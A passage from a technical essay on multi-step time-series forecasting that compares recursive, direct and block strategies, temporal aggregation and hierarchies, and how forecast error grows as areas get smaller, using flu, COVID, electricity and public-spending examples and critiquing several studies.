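New pairs won 70% of the experiments with random forests, which is less than expected by chance, and 97% with simple recurrent networks, which is clearly more. The average reduction in squared error was 5% for random forests, 14% for multilayer perceptrons, 15% for transformers, and 25% and 28% for the two kinds of recurrent network. These reductions are too favourable because the comparison takes the lowest error in each group after the results are known, whereas a forecaster has to pick a pair beforehand. The lowest of 16 noisy errors is also usually lower than the lowest of four, even if the new pairs are no better.

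Some of the wins also come from comparing very poor forecasts. On a dataset of weekly illness counts, new pairs won every experiment with recurrent networks and transformers, yet the average ratio of new to old error was 1.00. The networks' squared errors were 17 to 45 times those of the random forests.

Ranking each strategy across all the tasks gives better evidence, since a few lucky wins can't give a strategy a high overall rank. For both kinds of recurrent network, four new pairs ranked significantly above every existing strategy in the test. For all four of the partly tested model types, the best pair predicted the horizon in two halves by recursion, then corrected that forecast with a model that returned the whole horizon at once. These results make rectification worth trying with a recurrent network. But each pair uses at least two trained models, while plain recursion uses one, so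 some of the gain may come from the extra model rather than the strategy.

No strategy was best in every case, and *Stratify* advises forecasters to search for the best one for each task. A fair test of that advice would be to choose both a pair and an existing strategy on validation data, then compare the two on data used for neither choice. A forecaster with a short data history should keep the search small. With three or four candidates, such as recursion, one multi-output model and one block length in between, a strategy is much less likely to win by chance than with a hundred.

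### Why models falter on their own output

Block recursion feeds predictions back into the model less often, but it still does so, and this causes a problem that one-step accuracy doesn't measure. In training, the model's inputs are all real data. In forecasting, they include its own predictions, which are usually smoother than real data and may contain consistent errors. After a few steps, a flexible model may be working with inputs unlike anything in its training data. If a flu model was trained on counts up to 1,000 and its own forecast reaches 1,400, its next prediction could be almost anything.

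The problem can arise even in a one-coefficient model. In the earlier example of noisy admissions reports, the best one-week coefficient is 0.72, which accounts for the noise in the latest report. A prediction contains no new reporting noise, so the multiplier should be 0.9 from the second week on, but the recursive model keeps using 0.72.

Forecasters have three common remedies:

1. **Train on the error over several steps.** Run the model forward on its own output during training, add up the errors at every step, and adjust the parameters to reduce the total. This requires more computation, and the training can become unstable when small changes in the parameters have large effects many steps later.
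2. **Mix predictions into the training inputs.** Replace some of the real inputs with the model's own predictions, usually a few at first and more as training goes on. Machine-learning researchers call this scheduled sampling.
3. **Add noise to the training inputs.** The model then learns to give similar answers when its input is slightly wrong.

The table shows what each remedy does in the example with unlimited data. The last two columns give how much the squared error exceeds that of the best forecast from the latest report.

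| Training method | Coefficient | Extra error at one week | Extra error at four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real inputs, one-week error | 0.72 | 0% | 9% |
| Average error over weeks one to four | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Half real inputs, half one-week predictions | 0.77 | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Real inputs plus noise (10% of the variance) | 0.65 | 0.9% | 16% |
| Separate coefficients for reports and predictions | 0.72, then 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

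Training on several steps nearly removes the loss of accuracy at four weeks but makes the week-one forecast slightly less accurate. Mixing predictions into the training inputs halves the four-week loss. Adding noise to the inputs makes the forecast worse, because this model already shrinks its inputs too much and noise makes it shrink them more. Noise works better for a model that overreacts to small errors, causing its forecasts to diverge.

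The approach in the last row solves the problem completely by letting the model treat predictions differently from data. A DirRec strategy could do this if the forecaster trained each later model on predictions instead of real values. If the models are purely linear, though, a direct forecast could give the same result, because a linear prediction adds no information to the original inputs.

Before trying any of these, a forecaster should check that feedback is the cause. She can run the model over a past period twice, once on its own output and once with the true value supplied at every step, and compare the one-step errors. If the errors are equally large in both runs, training on predictions probably won't help much. Yang's networks, described earlier, had large accumulated errors even when he gave them the true past at every step.

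### Shorter blocks for longer forecasts

Researchers who forecast hundreds of steps with neural networks usually train one multi-output model for each horizon. In *To See Far, Look Close*, Ma, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on a shorter block and applied repeatedly would do better. They used eight recent models and six datasets. For most datasets, they trained each model with block lengths of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, then used every version to forecast all four horizons. They trained only on real inputs, with none of the remedies above.

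One of the datasets contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer. With 720 hours of input, all eight models forecast the next 720 hours more accurately when they predicted a 96-hour block eight times than when they predicted all 720 hours at once. Predicting in blocks lowered the squared error by 1% to 14%, and by 8% on average. This comparison is useful evidence because it uses 96-hour blocks for every model instead of searching for the best block length.

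The result did not hold for weather readings taken every ten minutes. On this data, squared error was 0.3% to 9% higher with 96-step blocks than with a single 720-step block for at least six of the eight models. A 96-step block covers four days of transformer readings but only 16 hours of weather readings, less than one daily cycle. This may explain part of the difference, and it suggests choosing a block long enough to contain the main cycle in the data.

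The paper's broader claims are weaker. Ma and colleagues stress that matching the block length to the horizon was best in only 23% of cases for the transformer data and 30% for the weather data. But if the choice among the four block lengths made no difference, matching would be best in 25% of cases.

They also report that a single model used at all four horizons beat models trained separately for each horizon in more than 80% of comparisons with the same input length. However, they count ties as wins, and the two models are identical at one of the four horizons, so a quarter of the comparisons are automatic wins. They also chose the single model by its evaluation scores. Even so, it performed about as well as the separate models, which is useful to anyone who would otherwise have to train and maintain four.

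Ma and colleagues explain the advantage of short blocks by examining how training adjusts a 720-step model. For each part of the forecast, they calculated the change in parameters that would most reduce the error. The changes for near and distant steps were almost unrelated, and sometimes opposed. The change for the whole forecast was most similar to the one for the last 384 steps and least similar to the one for the first 96, partly because the last part contains four times as many steps. A forecaster who wants to keep a single long block could give the early steps more weight in training.

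The same conflict matters if she trains a model for a long horizon and uses only the beginning of its forecast. For the first 96 hours of the transformer data, the squared error of PatchTST, a widely used transformer model, was 18% higher in the 720-hour version than in the 96-hour version. For DLinear, a simple linear model, it was 2% higher.

### Treating the horizon as an input

Another approach is to give the model the horizon as an input, so that one model can answer "what will demand be in 5 hours?" and "what will it be in 30?" separately. Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, write the forecast as

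$$\hat y_{t+h}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k(\text{history})\,\phi_k(h)$$

Each φ is a curve over the horizon, such as a gradual rise or a daily cycle, and the model learns one set of curves for all series. The history determines only the weights θ, which set how much each curve contributes to a forecast. Neighbouring horizons share information through the curves, which can lower estimation error.

Wolff and colleagues compared continuous-horizon forecasting with multi-output, direct and recursive strategies on 16 datasets containing more than 100,000 series. They used four types of neural network and kept the number of parameters similar across strategies, which avoids the extra-model problem in Stratify. The continuous-horizon forecast had a lower error than the multi-output forecast in 40 of the 64 combinations of network and dataset. Across all 64, its error was 2.6% lower on average. The difference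 was more than two standard errors in 20 combinations, of which 12 favored the continuous-horizon forecast and 8 the multi-output forecast. The continuous-horizon forecast also beat the recursive forecast in 58 of the 64 combinations, by 19% on average.

The gains over multi-output models were largest at long horizons. For hourly series forecast 48 steps ahead, the error was 5% to 49% lower, depending on the network. For yearly series, forecast at most six steps ahead, the two strategies were about equal. For one set of daily series, the multi-output forecast was more accurate with all four networks.

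The benchmark doesn't test the "continuous" part of the idea, though, because there the model learned a table of each curve's values at whole steps. That makes it close to a multi-output model built from 16 shared patterns. Wolff and colleagues tested unseen horizons in simulations, training on steps 1 to 12 and forecasting up to step 24. The continuous-horizon model beat recursion on all five simulated processes, by 3% to 6%. Recursion won in another simulation, of a very noisy linear autoregression, where a one-step model has the right form.

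The choice of strategy sometimes mattered less than the choice of model. On monthly tourism data, exponential smoothing had a lower error than every network under every strategy. Its error was 55% lower than that of a forecast repeating the last value, and the best network's was 41% lower.

### Pretrained models

Strategy also matters for pretrained time-series models, which developers train once on many series from many fields so that others can apply them to new series without refitting. Wolff and colleagues note that current models either return a fixed number of steps or use recursion, and cut off a long output when the user wants a shorter forecast. A user can't easily change this, but she can test for the weaknesses of each approach. If the model has a long fixed output, she can compare its first few steps with forecasts from a small model trained for that shorter horizon, since cutting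 off a long output can reduce accuracy. If the model uses recursion, she can check the steps just after the first block, where it first relies on its own predictions.

Her test period should also begin after the model's training data end, because a pretrained model may have seen the series she is testing it on, or closely related ones from the same months. That would break the rule that a forecast may use only data available at its origin, and the later horizons would look much easier to predict than they are.

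### Why long forecasts lose detail

Predicting every step at once stops errors from feeding into later predictions, but irreducible error still grows with the horizon. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) shows this. It compares nine neural networks on hourly prices for four cryptocurrencies, four exchange rates and four stock indices, at horizons of 4 and 24 hours, using 270 runs to tune the models and 648 to train the final versions. All nine networks predicted every hour at once, so the experiment compares network designs but does not compare recursive with direct strategies.

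A convolutional network called ModernTCN had the lowest error in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon. But its typical error on Bitcoin, the euro and the Dow Jones index was about 121% higher for the 24-hour forecasts than for the 4-hour ones. A random walk would give almost the same increase, 124%. Its squared error averages 2.5 times the one-step variance over steps 1 to 4 and 12.5 times over steps 1 to 24, and the square root of 12.5/2.5 is 2.24.

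The networks predicted the direction of the next price change correctly 50.08% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Saidd did not include a forecast that repeats the last price, so it is unclear from the results whether the best network would have beaten it.

Saidd also plotted forecasts against actual prices and found that the predicted swings became smaller at later steps. This is a normal result of training on squared error. The best forecast by that measure is the average of the possible outcomes, and an average of many paths is flatter than any one of them. In the earlier autoregression with φ = 0.9, the variance of the best 12-step forecasts is only 8% of the variance of the series. A planner who expected the future to vary as little as these forecasts would plan for far too few busy weeks.

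The same averaging blurs weather forecast maps. Machine-learned weather models are trained on decades of past conditions, and many forecast by recursion. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), for example, predicts six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 applications. Its developers trained it on errors over as many as 12 successive steps, or three days, which is the first remedy described above. This makes the model better at forecasting from its own output, but it also rewards blurring, because more of the training error comes from times when a storm's position is uncertain. Fine detail is lost first, since small weather systems become unpredictable sooner than large ones.

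Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast of 20 mm for each town has a total squared error of 2 × 20² = 800 whichever town is hit. A forecast of 40 mm for one town and none for the other has an error of zero if it is right and 2 × 40² = 3,200 if it is wrong, or 1,600 on average. Training on squared error therefore favours the blurred forecast, although neither town will get 20 mm. The two forecasts have the same average absolute error, 40 mm in total.

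A forecaster who needs realistic storms can train a model to generate many possible outcomes instead of one average. Each generated map would show 40 mm in one of the two towns, with about half the maps showing it in each. Averaging the maps would still give the 20 mm forecast, with its low squared error, and the full set would also give the 50% chance of a flood in each town. A single generated map would have, on average, twice the squared error of the 20 mm forecast, so a fair comparison has to score the whole set, for example with the WIS.

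The same applies to a flu season whose peak could come in any of three weeks. A forecast that averages over the possible peaks shows a single low, wide one, and a hospital that planned for it would be short of beds when the real peak came.

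## Choosing the time step: daily, weekly, monthly or annual

A government that wants to forecast next year's spending on IT contracts can predict 365 daily amounts, 12 monthly amounts or one annual total. The time step changes how many values the model has to predict and how much data it learns from. Thirteen years of records contain 13 annual totals, 156 monthly totals and about 4,750 daily totals. Adding up daily figures into weekly, monthly or annual totals is called temporal aggregation.

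Daily records can be added up into monthly ones, and they also show weekday patterns and the order of events. But they are noisier, because one large contract can make a day's spending many times the daily average while barely changing the year's total. A recursive daily model also must feed its own output back 364 times to cover a year, compared with 11 times for a monthly model.

### Do more steps mean more error?

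The extra observations from a shorter time step help less than one might expect. If a series is a random walk with a steady drift, the usual estimate of the drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them. The values in between make no difference, so daily data give no better estimate of long-run growth than annual data for the same years. Daily data are more useful for estimating weekly patterns and how quickly shocks fade.

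The extra steps can also do less harm than their number suggests. Suppose 90% of any gap between the number of patients in a hospital and its mean remains after a month. The equivalent daily coefficient is 0.9965, and applying it 365 times gives a multiplier of 0.28, the same as applying 0.9 twelve times. With 13 years of data, the standard error of the estimated coefficient is about 0.035 for monthly data and 0.0012 for daily data. Over a year, repeated multiplication enlarges a small error in the monthly coefficient about 4 times and a small error in the daily coefficient about 103 times. The typical error in the twelve-month multiplier is therefore almost the same, 0.131 with monthly data and 0.125 with daily data.

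The general theory also favours fine data. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2012), in *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes*, review results for linear models of the correct form. With known parameters, forecasting a total from fine data is at least as accurate as forecasting it from aggregated data. When the parameters are estimated, using fine data is strictly more accurate because they provide a larger sample. They also propose a hybrid method that estimates the model on fine data, converts it mathematically to the coarser step, and forecasts from the aggregated data. In some examples with 50 observations, the hybrid was more accurate than using fine data throughout, but they chose models for which aggregation loses little or no information, and they expect only moderate gains in practice.

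These results can reverse when the model is wrong. In *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies*, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2015) used an existing model of Belgium's monthly public deficit to generate artificial series with a trend and a seasonal pattern. They then forecast annual totals both by adding up monthly forecasts and by modelling the annual totals directly. The table gives the typical error of the summed monthly forecasts relative to the annual model's, so a negative number means the monthly forecasts were more accurate.

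| Monthly and annual models | 4 years of data, 1 year ahead | 12 years, up to 3 ahead | 20 years, up to 5 ahead | 40 years, up to 10 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct form, estimated parameters | −5% | −10% | −7% | −3% |
| ARIMA, chosen automatically | −64% | −1% | +6% | +28% |
| Exponential smoothing, chosen automatically | −21% | +69% | +102% | +150% |

ARIMA is a family of models that combines autoregression with past shocks and, where needed, differencing. With the correct model, 120 monthly steps gave slightly better annual forecasts than ten annual steps, so the large number of steps did not by itself reduce accuracy. The automatic methods did badly because seasonality and noise obscured the trend in the monthly data. No exponential smoothing model matched the monthly process, although one matched the annual process. The simulation lengthened the history and the horizon together,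 so it can't separate their effects, but missing a trend causes larger errors at ten years than at three.

### The procurement test

Moreira argues that finer time steps make long forecasts worse because recursion compounds errors. He tested ten models at six time steps on IT spending from 2012 to 2024 in Portugal's public contracts registry, and averaged the results over eight test periods. His main measure, the error in the total, is the gap between total forecast and total actual spending as a percentage of the actual total. The table shows six of the models.

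| Model | Annual | Quarterly | Monthly | Bi-weekly | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters | 37.8% | 20.8% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 65.5% | 425.9% |
| LSTM neural network | 41.5% | 27.1% | 19.7% | 35.9% | 34.6% | 4.4% |
| XGBoost (decision trees using past values) | 26.9% | 29.0% | 21.0% | 25.3% | 25.8% | 17.2% |
| Linear regression on time | 17.0% | 16.3% | 16.1% | 16.4% | 16.8% | 16.3% |
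| Repeat the last value | 18.1% | 17.2% | 26.5% | 44.7% | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| Average of recent values | 25.3% | 18.1% | 22.4% | 31.0% | 31.3% | 31.1% |

Moreira contrasts daily Holt-Winters, which collapsed with an error of 425.85%, with linear regression, which has no feedback and remained stable. But linear regression's annual total would hardly depend on the time step regardless of how recursion affects errors, because a straight line fitted to daily spending and summed by month is almost the same as one fitted to monthly spending.

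The other models don't fit the explanation well either. Repeating the last value can't compound an error, because the forecast for day 365 is the same number as the forecast for day 1. Moreira counts this method as recursive, yet it did slightly better with daily data than with monthly data. Its worst result came at the bi-weekly step, probably because one unusual fortnight can distort all 26 predictions. The average of recent values, which he classes as non-recursive, did worse with daily data than with monthly data, while XGBoost and the LSTM did better.

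Holt-Winters probably failed for a different reason. Its forecast is the sum of a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern. Feeding a forecast back into the method changes nothing, because the method updates these components only when an observation differs from the forecast. In the standard version, the error caused by a wrong trend grows in proportion to the horizon, not exponentially. The daily forecasts missed by an average of 4.71 million euros a day, and the total for the year was off by 1,706.53 million, or 4.68 million a day. Nearly all the daily errors within each test period must therefore have been in the same direction. A trend wrong by about 26,000 euros per day, roughly 2% of average daily spending, would be enough to cause an error this large over a year.

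Moreira's formula for a wrong AR(1) coefficient doesn't rescue the argument, because in a stable process the effect eventually fades, as shown earlier.

The LSTM's 4.35% error at the daily step also calls for caution. It comes from a single random seed and is the lowest among nearly sixty combinations of model and time step, so luck may have helped. The network's daily forecasts also explained 66% of the variation in spending during the test periods, while its monthly forecasts did worse than predicting the test-period average. This is odd because good daily forecasts should add up to good monthly ones. One possible reason, which the description of the test doesn't rule out, is that the network received actual recent spending as the test year went on. That would turn a one-year forecast into a series of one-day forecasts.

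Moreira acknowledges that he used only one spending series and one seed, and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. He also chose the settings for XGBoost and the neural networks on the first of the eight test periods, which gives these models a small advantage in the average.

A cleaner experiment would change the strategy and the time step separately. For example, a researcher could forecast the same annual total with four versions of one model: daily recursive, daily direct, monthly recursive and monthly direct. All four would use the same forecast origins, the same calendar span of past data and the same amount of tuning. If recursion causes the loss of accuracy, the gap between recursive and direct forecasts should be much wider for daily data than for monthly data. If both daily versions do badly, the cause is more likely to be noise or a poor model. The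 researcher would need many series, and several random seeds for each neural network.

### Good daily scores and bad annual totals

Moreira is right that a forecaster who needs an annual total should score the annual total. Suppose actual spending averages 1 million euros a day. Model A is off by 300,000 euros every day, with each error equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others. Model B is too high by 100,000 euros every day, so its mean absolute daily error is a third of model A's. Over 365 days, model A's errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.3 × √365 ≈ 5.7 million euros, or 1.6% of the annual total, while model B's add up to 36.5 million euros, or 10%.

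In general, if each forecast has a bias of b and an independent random error with variance s², the expected squared error of an h-day total is

$$h^2b^2+hs^2$$

When daily forecasts are added up, the bias term in the squared error grows with the square of the number of days, while the random term grows only in proportion to the number of days. A bias too small to notice in a daily score can therefore account for most of the error in the annual total.

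Choosing a model by its absolute error can even create such a bias. Suppose spending is 0.5 million euros on nine days out of ten and 6 million on the tenth, for an average of 1.05 million. Always forecasting 0.5 million gives a mean absolute error of 0.55 million, compared with 0.99 million for always forecasting the average, but it underestimates the year's total by more than half. Something similar may have happened in the Portuguese data. A daily ARIMA model with an extra predictor had a 10% lower absolute error than repeating the last value, but its error in the total was larger, at 32.6% compared with 23.9%.

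Daily Holt-Winters is a poor example of a hidden failure, however, because a simple comparison with a baseline would have exposed the problem. Its typical daily error was more than seven times the error from repeating the last value. Moreira notes that the Holt-Winters error was lower for daily data (5.34 million) than for monthly data (12.62 million), but the first figure is per day and the second per month. The daily error was nearly five times average daily spending, while the monthly error was a little over a third of average monthly spending.

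### Forecasting at a coarser step and splitting the result

If daily data are too noisy to model well, a forecaster can predict weekly or monthly totals and divide them among the days. For example, if she forecasts spending of 8 million euros next week and Mondays usually account for a quarter of the week's spending, her forecast for Monday is 2 million euros. According to Moreira, Nikolopoulos and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2011 for products that sell only occasionally. Daily sales of such a product are mostly zero, but its monthly totals may look like an ordinary series.

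*Forecasting* cites evidence that aggregation can improve forecasts for both slow- and fast-selling products. It adds that a single time step can work better than combining several when the seasonal pattern is strong. A coarser step loses information about weekday patterns and the order of events. If advertising raises sales a few days later, the order is visible in daily data, but in monthly data the two may simply appear to rise together.

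### Combining several time steps

A forecaster can use several time steps together in a temporal hierarchy. She makes separate forecasts at each step, then adjusts them so that the shorter periods add up to the longer ones. This is reconciliation applied to time instead of places. Suppose her half-year forecasts are 48 and 52, which add up to 100, but her annual forecast is 110. If the half-year errors are independent and equally large, the annual total should have twice the error variance of each half. Weighting the forecasts accordingly gives 50.5 and 54.5 for the halves and 105 for the year.

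Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested this on 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition, a public forecasting contest. They combined forecasts made at six time steps, from monthly to annual. With the simplest weights, combining cut the error in forecasts of the next annual total by 25% for exponential smoothing and 33% for ARIMA, compared with the annual model alone. Adding up the monthly forecasts cut it by 20% and 29%, so most of the gain came from using monthly data. Monthly forecasts up to 18 months ahead improved by only 3% to 4%.

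They also forecast 13 weekly series from UK emergency departments. The hierarchy's annual error was 42.9% lower than a separate annual model's, but that model was easy to beat because it had less than four years of data to learn from. Weekly forecasts improved by 16% to 19% up to 13 weeks ahead and by 5% over the full year.

### Temporal hierarchies for COVID-19 admissions

*Forecasting COVID-19 with Temporal Hierarchies and Ensemble Methods* (Shandross, Ray and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to daily US hospital admissions, one to 28 days ahead. Daily admissions suit the method because hospitals report fewer at weekends and often record the rest on Monday. A weekly total removes that pattern but takes longer to show a change in the epidemic's direction.

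The researchers built hierarchies whose top level ranged from one to twelve weeks, and fitted an ARIMA model at every level. They used only data available on each forecast date. They compared the models on an earlier period, then tested fewer of them on November 2021 to October 2022, which covered the Omicron wave and a smaller one. The table gives the relative WIS of the main models, where 1 is the score of a baseline that repeats the previous day's value.

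| Model | States | Nation |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of all teams in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Hierarchy up to six weeks, fourth root of admissions | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Hierarchy up to six weeks, raw admissions | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Daily ARIMA, raw admissions | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Daily ARIMA with a weekly cycle, raw admissions | 1.05 | 1.24 |

The best hierarchy, which combined forecasts at steps of one day and one, two, three and six weeks, ranked second of 14 models for the states and third for the nation. Its gain over the daily ARIMA models comes partly from taking the fourth root of admissions, which makes fluctuations more even in size between quiet and busy periods. On raw admissions, the hierarchy's average WIS for the states was about 8% to 9% lower than the daily models'. Taking the fourth root lowered it by a further 13%.

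The third place for the nation also slightly overstates how well a forecaster would have done. The six-week hierarchy on raw admissions was the best hierarchy for national forecasts in the earlier period, but a forecaster who chose it for that reason would have finished seventh in the test. For the states, the hierarchy that did best in the earlier period also did best in the test.

The hierarchy helped least at short horizons, probably because forecasts for longer blocks react slowly to a sudden change. In the first week, its relative WIS was 0.94 for the states and 1.06 for the nation, the latter worse than the baseline. In weeks two to four, it was between 0.80 and 0.88. The first-week forecasts for the states were also worse than the baseline during the Omicron wave, at 1.06, but scored 0.69 in the calmer wave that followed.

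Shandross and colleagues ran no significance tests, and two waves are a small sample. An average of several daily ARIMA models scored 1.01 for the states, so averaging similar models isn't enough to explain the hierarchy's gain. Shandross and colleagues suggest also averaging ARIMA models fitted at different time steps, which would show whether the gain comes from reconciliation or just from using more than one time step.

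## Why smaller areas are harder to forecast

Adding up county flu data into a state total smooths the series, much as adding up days into months does. Much of the unpredictable variation in each county cancels out in the state total, but a forecaster working on a single county still faces all of it. Some of the county's extra error is irreducible, and better models or data could remove the rest.

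### Chance in small counts

Even a forecaster who knows the exact expected number of flu cases in a county next week will usually be wrong, because who catches flu and who sees a doctor are partly luck. If cases occur independently, the variance of the count equals its expected value, n. The typical error is then √n cases, or 1/√n as a share of the expected count. That share is 1% for 10,000 expected cases, 10% for 100 and 50% for 4. A county with 4 expected cases will have either fewer than 2 or more than 7 about one week in seven.

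Flu cases aren't independent, because people infect each other. If cases arrive in clusters of four, such as whole households, the relative error for 100 expected cases doubles from 10% to 20%. Early news of an outbreak in a nursing home might reduce the extra error from clustering, but no model can remove the original 10%.

A forecaster can reduce the error that comes from chance variation in past counts. If she repeats last week's count when 100 cases are expected, her error is 14%, because it includes last week's chance variation as well as next week's, rather than the 10% from next week's variation alone. Averaging the last four weeks lowers the error to 11% if the underlying rate is steady, but during a fast rise the average would lag behind the epidemic.

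Smaller areas are harder to forecast at every horizon, but the relative gap narrows at longer horizons because uncertainty about the epidemic grows and count noise doesn't. Suppose not knowing the growth rate causes an error of 10% at one week and 40% at four weeks in every area. For a county with 25 expected cases in either week, count noise adds an independent error of 20%. The county's total error is then 22% at one week, compared with 10% for the state, and 45% at four weeks, compared with 40% for the state.

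### How errors cancel in a total

Take N equally large counties whose errors all have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the error in their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

If the errors of 100 counties are uncorrelated, the typical error of their average is 0.10 times that of a single county. With a correlation of 0.2, the figure is 0.53 for ten counties and 0.46 for 100. Adding more counties hardly reduces it further, because it can't fall below √0.2, or about 0.45.

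Shared errors therefore limit how accurate the state forecast can be. Some can't be reduced, such as the effect of a new flu strain that nobody has detected. Others come from the model. For example, a forecaster who forgets that clinics close over Christmas will be wrong in every county that week, but she can easily fix the mistake.

In *Forecasting residential heating and electricity demand with scalable, high-resolution, open-source models*, Lee and Drouin (2025) tested how much shared errors matter. They predicted hourly electricity use in individual buildings in the US Mid-Atlantic, then added up the predictions for groups of 2,500. The average error was 2.0% when they drew each building's reading from a different time, so that the errors had little in common, and 28.8% when all the readings came from the same hour.

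A weak correlation between buildings' errors is enough to raise the error for a group of 2,500 from 2.0% to 28.8%. An error of 2.0% for 2,500 independent buildings implies an error of about 100% for one building, since √2,500 is 50. An error of 28.8% for the group then implies a correlation of roughly 0.288², or 0.08. A utility that looked at only a few pairs of buildings might not notice a correlation this small.

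Much of this shared error could probably be reduced. Lee and Drouin's model used weather, building features and the time, but no past electricity use, so it couldn't adjust its forecasts when the whole region had used more than expected in the last hour. They say the quality of the weather data is critical for forecasts of large groups.

A consistent bias also remains when you add forecasts together. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks in short term load forecasting* (2025) reports that the sum of neural networks' household forecasts predicted total demand less accurately than a simple seasonal forecast. The networks tended to underestimate spikes in demand, so their errors didn't cancel out. Training on absolute error can cause this underestimation, as in the earlier example of daily spending.

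### The measured curve for electricity

Electricity meters make it possible to draw the whole curve from one home to a city. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, used a year of hourly readings from more than 180,000 customers in California. They formed random groups of between one and 100,000 homes, with 50 groups of each size, and forecast each group's demand an hour ahead. They then fitted this formula to the typical error as a percentage of average demand:

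$$\text{error}(W)=\sqrt{\frac{a}{W^{p}}+c}$$

W is the group's average hourly demand in kilowatt-hours, which is close to the number of homes because the average home used 1.05 kilowatt-hours an hour. With p = 1, the formula has the same form as the one for correlated counties. The first term is the part of the error that cancels, and √c is the floor. The table gives the errors implied by the fitted curves for two models. Both use demand at the same hour yesterday, but one adds demand in the last hour and the other adds demand in the last three hours.

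| Average demand (kWh per hour) | Last hour | Last three hours | If all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Two more hours of history nearly halved the error floor, so part of what Sevlian and Rajagopal call irreducible error must be model error. The better model made no difference for a single home. The fitted error at 1 kWh stayed between 53% and 56% across all five models they tried, including a neural network. Their suggestion that most methods for forecasting very small groups merely fit noise may be too strong, because these models had no data on whether anyone was at home.

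Forecast error depended more on the amount of electricity used than on the number of customers. Small and medium-sized businesses used about nine times as much as homes on average, but the two groups' error curves were similar when plotted against demand. At 9 kWh, the curves imply an error of 19% for businesses and 20% for homes. By the same logic, a county's expected number of flu cases should matter more than its population, so a county that is fairly easy to forecast in a bad season can be nearly impossible to forecast in a mild one.

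In a separate test at longer horizons, the floor rose from 1.3% at one hour to 10.9% at four, while the error for a single home was between 51% and 85%, with no clear trend. The relative gap between one home and a very large group narrowed sharply, as in the flu example above. But a different model, which used temperature and forecast the whole next day, had a floor of only 6.5%, so much of the 10.9% must have come from the four-hour model.

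Single homes don't always behave this way. In *Short-term Load Forecasting at Different Aggregation Levels with Predictability Analysis*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that forecasts for small groups of Irish homes had much larger errors a day ahead than an hour ahead. Recent demand evidently helped predict those homes' demand an hour ahead.

Newer models still forecast small groups less accurately than large ones. Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained time-series models on 54 energy datasets in *FETS Benchmark*. For Chronos-2, the most accurate model overall, the median error was about 4% of average demand in a category that includes whole countries, and 79% for residential demand. Error also fell steadily as they added together the demand of more households, factories or car-charging stations.

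Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) compared three levels of local grid in *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*. A substation serves several feeders, and each feeder is a cable that supplies a group of homes. The table gives the average percentage error of forecasts for every half-hour of the next day. The simple average is the mean demand at the same time of day over the past week.

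| Level | Chronos-2, all times | Simple average, all times | Chronos-2, high demand | Simple average, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal area | 7.7% | 9.8% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| Substation | 15.8% | 15.0% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| Feeder | 22.8% | 20.6% | 16.1% | 22.8% |

Chronos-2 seems to lose its advantage over the simple average at the smaller levels, except when demand is high. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues used its 70th percentile as the forecast for substations and feeders, to avoid underestimating peaks. This makes the forecast too high at most other times, so the comparison across all times understates how well the model could do. The postal areas are Swiss and the rest of the data is British, so comparing substations with feeders is a better test of the effect of area size.

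### Local data and local borders

A county has as many weeks of data as its state, but each week contains less information. In the earlier example of noisy hospital reports, raising the noise from 20% to 50% of the variance would lower the best one-week coefficient from 0.72 to 0.45, so the forecast would respond much less to a real change. Fitting one model to many counties can reduce estimation error, but it can't make the latest count less noisy.

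Irregular reporting also matters more in small places. If one hospital reports late, the total for a state with a hundred hospitals is about 1% too low, but the count for a county with only two might be cut in half. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had this problem with electricity meters, because the number sending readings varied from one half-hour to the next. They forecast demand per reporting meter instead of total demand, so missing meters don't look like a fall in demand.

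Movement across county borders also makes forecasting harder, though better data could reduce the error it causes. People may catch flu at work in one county and appear in the records of another, so a model that uses only one county's data will treat imported infections as random shocks. State forecasts are less affected because most of these journeys begin and end in the same state.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Combinational Recommendation of Vaccinations, Mask-Wearing, and Home-Quarantine to Control Influenza in Megacities*, modelled such movement inside Shenzhen, a Chinese city of more than 10 million people. They used travel surveys and the phone records of 5.8 million people to simulate who met whom, hour by hour and building by building. The city recorded only 14,473 confirmed cases over the five months they studied. Spread over its 673 communities, that is about 22 each,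 or one a week, which is hard to predict even with detailed data on movement.

### The right peak in the wrong place

A forecast can describe an event correctly but put it in the wrong county or week. Under most scores, this mistake counts twice, which forecasters call the double penalty: once where the forecast event didn't happen and once where the real one did.

In one Irish home that Peng and colleagues describe, for example, electricity demand peaked in the morning, around dinner and late in the evening, but the pattern shifted somewhat the next day. Suppose a home uses 0.5 kWh in every half-hour except one, when someone cooks and it uses 3 kWh. A forecast that puts a peak of the right size half an hour early is 2.5 kWh too high in one period and 2.5 kWh too low in the next, for a total absolute error of 5 kWh. A flat forecast of 0.5 kWh misses the peak entirely, but its total error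 is only 2.5 kWh.

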